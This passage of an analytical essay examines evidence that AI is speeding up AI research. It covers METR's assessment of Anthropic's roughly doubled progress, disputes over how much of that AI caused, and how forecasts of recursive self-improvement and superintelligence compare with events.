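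The follow-up also shows that automation is uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models. If researchers need both kinds of work, the harder kind limits how much time the agents save them.

The most useful indicator may be the share of its research budget that a company spends on running AI researchers, which would give a direct estimate of AI's weight in research. The share of computing that OpenAI uses for internal coding has increased 100-fold, but this doesn't show AI's weight without a starting figure. A rise from 0.01% to 1% would hardly matter, while a rise from 0.3% to 30% would change the whole research process. Udinmwen reports that some of OpenAI's top researchers now use up to $23,000 worth of computing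 a day on coding agents. That is probably far more than their daily wage, but it describes only the heaviest users.

### What developers report and what trials measure

Researchers' own estimates of uplift are much higher than the best controlled measurement, which is also the oldest. In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced developers to work on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer with AI, a result that *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* also mentions. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards still estimated a 20% cut.

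The developers' estimate of a 20% time saving implies an uplift of 1.25, but their actual uplift was 1/1.19, or 0.84, so they overestimated it by a factor of about 1.5. If the Anthropic engineers who reported a fourfold uplift in 2026 made the same error, their true uplift would be 2.7. The trial is good evidence that people misjudge their own productivity. But there is no particular reason to think the error has stayed the same size, and today's agents are far more capable than the tools tested, so the trial is poor evidence of how much AI helps people now.

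Such trials also become harder to run as AI improves, because the developers who benefit most may refuse to work without it. METR has since tried other methods, such as the survey of technical workers that found uplifts of 1.4 to 2. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) also mentions automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts.

Anthropic staff's estimates of their uplift from AI have risen quickly. Todd reports that in February 2026 the company's researchers put their median uplift from Claude Opus 4.6 at 2x, and that the average for Mythos was 4x. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that by November, staff were informally estimating about 12x with the company's internal models. The surveys may not have asked the same people the same question. If they did, and people exaggerated by the same factor each time, the sixfold rise would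 be real even though the levels were wrong, and it would be the growing gain that self-acceleration requires.

METR reviewed Anthropic's February survey and found that it provided little evidence about the risk from automated research. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also criticised how Anthropic had framed the questions.

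Todd cites a lower estimate from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who put the true uplift for Mythos at about 1.6. Because research also needs computing power, Todd expects this to make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

A gain of that size would be hard to detect in public data. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, the ECI should rise by about 17.6 points a year. If algorithms improved 1.2 times as fast, it would rise by 19. The difference of 1.4 points a year is little more than the gap between the scores of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

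METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that overall progress at the company roughly doubled. A doubling would be much easier to see, since the ECI would rise by about 35 points a year. It rose by about 22 points a year between April, when Mythos had an estimated 161 points, and November, when Fable 5.2 had 174. That is somewhat faster than the calculation predicts without acceleration, but much slower than it predicts for a doubling. However, an error of two points in either score would change the rate by more than three points a year, and Todd thought the estimate for Mythos was probably slightly too high.

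## Is AI the cause of Anthropic's faster progress?

Public scores are too sparse to show whether a developer's rate of progress has doubled, but Anthropic has many more measurements and let METR see some of them. On 5 November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can partly check the doubling but can hardly check the 80% estimate.

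### What METR saw and what it could publish

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The team saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to test those models itself. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave the team free use of its models for the work.

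Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published text, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. It said this information could help other developers speed up. METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose where a redaction mattered, but it acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement more than they should.

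### Mythos and the old trend

The main published measure is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also covers models that Anthropic has not released.

In spring 2026 the public AECI scores were ambiguous. Anthropic had fitted a straight line to eight of its models up to Claude Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released afterwards, scored one point above the line, well within the usual error.

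If AI had sped up all of Anthropic's research, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too, so its ordinary score suggested that Mythos was better mainly because it was larger. But Opus 4.7 came out so soon after Mythos Preview that research done with Mythos could hardly have affected it.

METR dated each model to the day when most Anthropic employees could use it, so models that the company never released could go on the same chart as public ones. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds that the newer internal models continue along a steeper line, which does not fit a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old pace. The public models alone could fit that pattern.

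### How large is the acceleration?

METR found that Anthropic's progress, as measured by the AECI, was 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The result depends heavily on how one analyses the scores.

| Analysis | Recent pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
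| METR's overall judgement | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from different assumptions about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, and most of these fit the data about equally well. So the published scores alone are compatible with almost no acceleration. METR also used the redacted evidence to reach its overall judgement, which not everyone on its team agreed with.

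Anthropic also made relatively slow progress for a while before late 2025, which makes the later increase look larger. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, puts the recent slope at about 29 points a year, so the earlier one must have been about 15. If Anthropic's normal pace was 20 points a year, the recent slope would be only 1.45 times as fast.

Part of the increase could still be a one-time jump. dprkay redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and a steeper line after it, and a new slope 1.63 times the old one fitted the data quite well. Delaying the change in slope until ten weeks after an early version of Mythos raised the ratio to 1.69. If the jump was real, these lower slopes are better for extending the trend, because a jump adds to the score only once.

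### Why METR credits AI

METR looked for other causes and is confident it can rule out one, faster growth in training compute. An unusually large training run had been one of the most likely explanations for Mythos. Other explanations besides AI remain, since Anthropic could have hired better researchers, bought better data or found an important new method without much help from AI.

METR thinks that such factors probably played a large part when progress sped up in late 2025. It attributes most of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI, but describes its 80% figure as subjective and substantially uncertain. It is plausible that AI's contribution grew, because Anthropic's models were much less useful for research in 2025. An acceleration can also start for one reason and continue for another. For example, a new training method may bring large gains at first and then run out of easy improvements,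 while AI takes over more of the work. However, METR's specific reasons for the 80% figure are redacted.

AI could speed up Anthropic's progress by making experiments quicker to implement. In the published interviews, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas. Other researchers gave different explanations. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mention hiring, one of them as the biggest factor. Another prefers an explanation that does not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration came from AI.

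METR reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers saw early signs of this. The 80% therefore mostly measures how much AI helps people with their research.

Finding the speed-up due to AI alone requires dividing the total speed-up between AI and other factors. If progress became twice as fast and AI accounted for 80% of that speed-up on a logarithmic scale, AI alone would have made progress 2^0.8, or about 1.7, times as fast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also arrives at 1.7. The other factors alone would have made progress 2^0.2, or about 1.15, times as fast.

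### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Ajeya Cotra of METR, who did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence, argues that AI must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two, and estimates a factor of about ten.

Effective compute grows through more training compute and better algorithms. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must supply all the acceleration. Suppose training compute and algorithms each normally add one doubling a year. Getting four doublings a year instead of two would then require three from algorithms, so they must improve three times as fast. If algorithms normally supply two-thirds of the growth, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable but widens the range to between 2 and 3 because METR's estimates of the acceleration and of AI's share are uncertain. With growth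 rates of fivefold for training compute and threefold for algorithms, algorithms would have to improve about 3.5 times as fast.

To convert a speedup in algorithmic progress into a speedup in labour, Cotra assumes that labour and experimental computing have equal weights in research, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, and that experimental computing has grown no faster than before. Research effort then rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to become four to nine times as productive (2² to 3²) to double or triple research effort. The conversion also assumes that researchers don't duplicate each other's work (λ = 1). If they do, labour has to speed up even more.

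The table repeats the calculation for other weights of labour. One-third is the estimated share of salaries in development costs, and 0.55 comes from a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

| Weight of labour | Labour speed-up if algorithms improve 2 times as fast | 2.5 times as fast | 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 0.50 | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |

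Cotra then allows for diminishing returns. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, and Anthropic's human workforce still grows at about its old rate. AI therefore has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months, the necessary speed-up may have risen to about tenfold, up from between fourfold and ninefold.

The necessary speed-up of labour could be larger. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency usually triples each year, but has improved 2.5 times as fast for the past four months. It is then about 1.7 times what it would have been on the old trend. If the returns to research (r) are 1, research effort must rise by a further factor of 1.7 to keep up this pace, which requires labour to rise by a further factor of three. The necessary speed-up of labour therefore rises from 6.3 to about 19. If r is 2, it rises to about 11.

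Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up of labour to having employees who do everything ten times as fast, including thinking and talking to each other. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this serial labour acceleration. If it were fourfold, AI would help Anthropic as much as having employees who worked four times as fast without AI. Hiring four times as many people would help less, because they would duplicate work and have to coordinate.

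Cotra's estimate roughly matches the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic staff reported, but METR treats the staff figure as very loose evidence because it comes from informal Slack polls with emoji votes. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR tried to infer uplift from the eightfold increase in code merged per Anthropic engineer. If that code is as good and concise as before, every standard economic model he considered implies a more than twofold uplift. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, and even if those assumptions hold, the uplift could be only slightly above twofold, which is far below tenfold.

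The calculation also magnifies any error in its starting estimate. If Anthropic's overall progress were only 1.4 times as fast, and algorithms normally supplied half of it, algorithms would have to improve 1.8 times as fast. With equal weights, that would require a 3.2-fold speed-up in labour, before allowing for diminishing returns. Under the same assumptions, overall progress 2.9 times as fast would require a 23-fold speed-up. Cotra's tenfold figure is reasonable if every assumption holds, but it is not an independent measurement of how much AI helps.

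### Did researchers also get more computing?

The assumption that experimental computing stayed on its old path may be wrong. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, published on 28 November, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's model, in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

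Suppose that AI makes labour K times as productive. Researchers now have K times as many ideas to test, so each extra chip is worth more than before. If the price of chips doesn't change, it pays to add chips until there are as many per idea as there used to be, which means K times as many. Progress then speeds up by

K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

On a logarithmic scale, labour supplies 55% of this gain and computing 45%. Tadepalli applies these shares to the 80% of the acceleration that METR credits to AI. He therefore attributes 44% of the total acceleration (0.55 × 80%) to AI's direct effect on labour and 36% to research computing. The other 20% is still attributed to other causes.

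METR's findings are consistent with this. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing used to train models, but that is separate from the computing used for experiments. One of the researchers METR interviewed also said that code was no longer a bottleneck, leaving only ideas and computing.

Tadepalli accepts that the price of extra computing probably rises, since Anthropic has to buy scarce chips or take them from customers. Anthropic would then add fewer chips, and AI would account for more of the faster progress. But for AI's share to reach 80%, the cost of an additional unit of computing would have to grow about 2.5-fold each time research computing doubled. AI's share could also be that high if Anthropic responded slowly, but only if it had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a year. Tadepalli finds that implausible because leading developers constantly reconsider how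 to divide their chips.

The weight of labour could also be lower than 0.55. If it is one-third, AI's direct share falls from 44% to 27%.

Tadepalli infers the extra computing from Anthropic's incentives rather than measuring it. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But this spending includes computing for customers. Computing was also growing rapidly during the old trend, so it can explain an acceleration only if research computing started to grow even faster.

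Anthropic could have sped up research only so much by reallocating chips. Suppose that research already used half of its computing a year ago and that its total computing stayed on trend. Even if Anthropic had stopped serving customers altogether, research computing could only have doubled relative to its old path. To make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, AI would have had to triple researchers' productivity, because 3^0.55 × 2^0.45 is about 2.5. AI's direct share of the whole acceleration would then be about 53%. Tadepalli's lower figure therefore requires either that research used a smaller share of computing to begin with or that Anthropic bought chips faster than before.

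Extra research computing would also weaken Cotra's conclusion. If labour and experimental computing grew together, algorithms could improve 2.5 times as fast with a labour speed-up of only 2.5, instead of 6.3. In the example with r = 1 and four months of faster progress, the labour speed-up needed would be about 4.3 instead of 19.

### Does the extra computing count as AI's effect?

Tadepalli's charitable reading of the 80% is that METR may have counted the extra research computing as part of AI's contribution, because Anthropic would have had little use for it without AI. The next table shows why both ways of counting can be right. It uses Tadepalli's formula and assumes that AI makes labour 2.5 times as productive.

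| AI assistance | Extra research computing | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 1.0 |
| yes | no | 1.7 |
| no | yes | 1.5 |
| yes | yes | 2.5 |

If Anthropic would not have added the extra chips without AI, then removing AI lowers the speed from 2.5 to 1, and by that test AI caused the whole acceleration. But removing only the extra chips lowers the speed from 2.5 to 1.7, so the acceleration also depended on them. Because the two effects multiply, each makes the other more valuable, and there is no single correct way to divide the credit.

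The right comparison depends on the forecast. To estimate how much slower Anthropic would be without AI, it makes sense to include the computing that AI made worthwhile. To estimate what happens when chips run short, a forecaster has to separate AI's direct effect from the effect of that added computing. Moving chips from other uses to research can raise the pace only until research has them all. Chips bought with revenue from better AI are part of the money loop, which can continue for longer but depends on factories and investors. If Tadepalli is right, Anthropic's acceleration is weaker evidence for an explosion from software alone than METR's 80% suggests.

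The same ambiguity affects Anthropic's safety rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises the July 2026 version, Anthropic reaches the threshold when two conditions hold:

- it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research
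- this is plausibly attributable to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in computing or other inputs.

In August Anthropic publicly reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

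Anthropic has since said in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic already has. METR's estimate nearly meets the first condition, but that condition refers to the fastest sustained pace, and METR used the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, which includes the slow stretch before late 2025. The second condition requires only a plausible link to AI, which even Tadepalli's 44% might satisfy. But if Anthropic counts additional research chips as faster growth in computing, it could argue that much of the acceleration falls outside the definition.

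### One company and the whole field

Anthropic's data can show that progress sped up at one leading developer while AI was doing more of its research, but they are a poor basis for estimating how much the whole field has sped up. METR's estimate of the speedup fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

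Some causes of faster progress at one company also slow others down. If Anthropic hires an excellent researcher from Google DeepMind, its progress may speed up while the field gains little. The same applies if Anthropic buys chips that a competitor then can't buy. A company that was behind can also improve quickly for a while by adopting ideas that others have already tested.

The public record could also understate other companies' progress, because they may have unreleased models that would raise the estimate, as Anthropic's did. Epoch AI found a speed-up across the field, but this does not resolve the question, because it came with the first reasoning models in 2024, more than a year before the change that METR measured.

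Anthropic's own figures mainly cover tasks with clear answers. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how well these figures apply to more complex work. More and more of the benchmarks are also close to their maximum scores, which makes further progress harder to measure.

Comparable data from several companies would be much more informative. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their research AI performs and how they allocate their computing, and gives Anthropic's current figures. One set of figures cannot show whether research computing has grown faster than before, but several years of figures could. If OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all sped up while their combined staff and research computing stayed on trend, hiring from each other or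 adding chips could not explain the speedup, and AI would be a much more likely cause.

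## How have forecasts that model the feedback done?

Before METR studied Anthropic, several groups had published forecasts in which AI speeds up its own development. Some gave dates or growth rates that can now be checked. Most of the forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, or about milestones on the way to it.

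### Models based on the computing AGI needs

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, and projected when developers would have that much effective compute. The median date was 2050.

Tom Davidson's compute-centric model of 2023 kept this approach and added feedback. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that Davidson's model splits research on AI software and hardware into many tasks, and AI takes over more of them as effective compute grows. The model calculates research effort from the share of tasks that AI does and the computing available for experiments and for running AI. An equation like Jones's turns that effort into better algorithms, which raise effective compute again. Epoch AI's GATE model of 2025 works similarly but includes the rest of the economy, so the model also determines how much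 is invested in AI.

In both models, the date of AGI depends mostly on how much effective compute full automation requires, which nobody can measure in advance. How quickly AI goes from automating 20% of tasks to automating all of them depends on how much more effective compute full automation requires. If it requires 10,000 times as much, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, the transition takes four years without feedback and less with it.

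Davidson's model, with its original settings, predicted AGI in 2040. Computing and algorithms then grew faster than Davidson had assumed, and new data on these ordinary inputs moved the forecast about a decade earlier, to a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE's median settings give 2034.

### AI 2027 and its superexponential curve

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might automate its own development and become superintelligent (much better than the best people at virtually all intellectual work) by the end of 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

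The *Timelines Forecast* behind the AI 2027 scenario includes a model that extends the trend in METR's time horizon until AI becomes a "superhuman coder". The forecasters estimated how much AI sped up research at the time and how much a superhuman coder would, then filled in the values between.

Critics objected that the early date relied on an assumed superexponential curve, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 5/0.1 = 50 months, whether the horizon starts at one second or one hour. The date when the horizon becomes infinite therefore depends on the first doubling time and the assumed 10%, not on how capable AI is at the start.

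The forecasters defend the superexponential curve by arguing that they expect AI to eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, so the time horizon should become infinite at some point. That supports some kind of superexponential curve but doesn't determine how steep it is or when it starts to bend. In the original model, median settings gave a superhuman coder in January 2027 with the superexponential curve and in September 2028 with an exponential one. The choice matters even more in the AI Futures Model, which replaced the original in December 2025. With Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, an exponential curve delays the full automation of coding by five years, to 2034.

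The new model moved the forecast arrival of a superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of the five years to weaker feedback before AI fully automates coding. Revised settings, slower growth in computing and staff, and including experimental computing each added about one year.

The largest correction concerned the feedback, not the disputed curve. The old model had left out diminishing returns to software research. It implied that if AI permanently doubled research productivity, algorithmic efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. In Jones's equation, the growth rate doubles at first but gradually returns to its old level, and efficiency ends up 2^r times as high as it would have been. A programming error had also exaggerated how much AI would help before it became a superhuman coder.

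The AI Futures Model also tracks research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. Once AI writes all the code, a shortage of computing power for experiments limits the benefit of more code. Whether progress then accelerates depends mainly on how fast AI's research taste improves compared with how fast ideas get harder to find. In the median case, if only taste improved, each doubling of AI's uplift to research would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings got shorter.

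### A simulation that starts at full automation

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, begins when AI can replace every human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies that each think 30 times as fast. Computing stays fixed, and AI labour grows in proportion to the quality of the software. The simulation draws three main numbers at random from wide ranges:

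- the initial speed-up of software progress, from 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8
- the returns to research (r), from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2
- the remaining room for better software, from 6 to 16 powers of ten.

As software approaches its limit, r falls by the same amount with each doubling until it reaches zero. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after one-sixth of the possible doublings. If software can still improve by a factor of ten billion, or about 33 doublings, acceleration stops after five or six. For values in the middle of these ranges, most of the extra progress therefore comes from the initial jump.

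Forethought estimates about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years. The room for improvement is the least certain of the three numbers. The simulation starts at full automation, which no company has reached, so nobody can check its results yet.

| Model | Exogenous | Endogenous | What the result depends on most |
|---|---|---|---|
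| Davidson's model (2023) | human labour, limits on how fast spending can rise | AI labour, algorithms, chip technology | effective compute needed for full automation |
| GATE (2025) | human labour | investment, algorithms, chips, economic output | effective compute needed for full automation |
| AI 2027's time-horizon model | computing, human staff | speed of software research | shape of the time-horizon curve, assumed speed-ups |
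| AI Futures Model | computing, human staff | AI coding, research taste, algorithms | capability needed to automate coding, growth of research taste |
| Forethought's simulation | computing, held fixed | AI labour, algorithms | initial speed-up, r, room for improvement |

### How the forecasts compare with events

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that the quantities forecast in the AI 2027 scenario changed at about 65% of the predicted pace in 2025. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026.

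METR's study of Anthropic, which found progress 1.9 times as fast as before, points the other way. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the part due to AI, a factor of 1.7, is five months ahead of the scenario, which would put Anthropic in about April 2027 of the story. That is about ten months later than the June 2026 implied by the earlier grading, in which the 19 months since publication had covered only about 14 months of the story (0.75 × 19). AI may have sped up research sooner than it changed the other things the scenario predicted, or the estimate of 1.7 may be too high.

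The corrected model did worse on this measure. In August 2026, even the version with the most aggressive settings gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026.

Whether Greenblatt was wrong depends on which estimate of the speed-up is right.

| Basis for the estimate | Speed-up of overall progress due to AI | Greenblatt's forecast |
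|---|---|---|
| METR's findings, as converted by Lifland and colleagues | 1.7 | much too low |
| Tadepalli's 44% share for AI's direct effect on labour | about 1.36 | slightly too low |
| OpenAI's survey of its researchers | 1.10 to 1.12 | slightly too high |

The last row comes from Tadepalli's *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use its best AI instead of GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli converts this into researchers working about 1.3 times as fast. The survey leaves out any speedup from GPT-5.2 itself, so it probably understates AI's total effect. Tadepalli also thinks the true figure is higher, though not by much.

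In an August 2025 survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked about faster progress of any kind. The respondents were eight specialists in forecasting AI and ten superforecasters, people with outstanding records in general forecasting contests. They estimated the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median probability of this threefold acceleration was 20% among specialists and 8% among superforecasters. Supposing that AI came to outperform people at month-long, open-ended research projects, the medians were 20.5% for specialists and 18% for superforecasters.

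The event has not happened, but it looks closer than it did in 2025. If effective compute grew tenfold a year from 2018 to 2024, it rose a million-fold, and matching that in two years takes growth of 1,000-fold a year. The usual pace, calculated earlier, is 15-fold a year, so twice that pace would be 15², or 225-fold a year. Anthropic would have to sustain a pace about 28% faster than that, on a log scale, for two years, starting by January 2027. Bigger budgets and new training methods would also count toward this growth.

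The superforecasters' lower figure fits a wider pattern. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of events and found that superforecasters underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still predicted progress that was too slow, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

### Superintelligence within a year?

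In November 2026 Cotra extrapolated the acceleration at Anthropic. If AI already makes researchers about ten times as fast, better AI should speed them up even more, and each improvement should then arrive sooner. Cotra concluded that extending this trend "naively" gives superintelligence within a year. Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, takes "naively" as an acknowledgement that the extrapolation is oversimplified.

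A simple example shows how compounding can lead to such an early date. At twice the old pace, Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress in the past year. Suppose the next two years' worth takes six months, the two after that take three months, and so on. Even if the steps continued forever, they would take only one year in total. If each step took 80% as long as the last, the total would be four years. If each step took a full year, progress would stay at double its old pace. We can't tell from one measured doubling of the pace which of these is right.

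Lifland and colleagues extended the recent data in several ways. The table gives the date each extension implies for a superhuman AI researcher, an AI that could do all AI research without people.

| What they extended | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only simulations that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Research taste, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
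| Degree of automation in Anthropic's research | late 2027 |
| Uplift reported by staff | mid-2028 |

The forecasters all now think such a researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The agreement between the methods is limited evidence, because most of them rely on data from the same company. The first method also keeps only simulations with an unusually large speed-up, which are the wrong ones to keep if METR's estimate is too high. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later.

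Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 and thinks 2027 is plausible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

Davidson, whose own models include the feedback, is also more cautious. His *Updates from METR report* (2026) looks at each link in the feedback separately. More capable AI seems to add much more research labour than he had thought, since Anthropic's labour grew a great deal while its models' scores rose by only about two years' worth of progress. But he has little evidence on how far extra labour can make up for a shortage of experimental computing. A twofold speed-up rules out only the most extreme bottlenecks and is compatible with a ceiling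 at several times today's pace. He concludes that it "could still go either way".

Tadepalli doubts both the size of the speed-up and its consequences. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI, and he suspects the researchers would disagree. Google DeepMind has also nearly caught up in public models, although its published results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's picture of Anthropic. If better internal AI determined who leads, DeepMind should have fallen further behind. This is weak evidence, because DeepMind could have caught up by adopting known methods or using more computing power.

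Tadepalli's other objection applies even if METR is right. An AI that can do all AI research may still need data from other fields to match the experts in them, and METR studied only research at an AI company. Acceleration at Anthropic is therefore much better evidence for automated AI research in 2027 than for superintelligence that year.

### What so short a record can show

Forecasters have revised their dates before events could test them. Between April and December 2025, the median-settings date for a superhuman coder slipped by five years. Less than a year later, the same forecasters expected a still more capable system in 2027. If they are right, the original model will have given a better date than the corrected one, even though it contained a programming error and left out diminishing returns. But one accurate date would not show that the original model described the feedback correctly.

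Short-term accuracy is also weak evidence of who is right in the long term. Epoch AI compared forecasts of AI progress in 2025 from people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later. The later group's forecasts were slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two groups expected similar near-term benchmark scores and disagreed about what would follow from them.

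The best single test so far is the speed-up to which the August model gave a 4% chance. Suppose a rival model had given it 40%. If we knew the speed-up had happened, the result would favour the rival by ten to one. But suppose METR's method would always produce an estimate this high if the speed-up were real, and would do so a quarter of the time if the true speed-up were smaller. The chance of seeing the estimate is then 55% under the rival model (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25) and 28% under the August model (0.04 + 0.96 × 0.25), so the result favours the rival by only about two to one.

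Events in 2027 will make it clearer which forecasts are more accurate. If people still direct most of the leading developers' research at the end of that year, nearly all the dates in the last table will have been too early.
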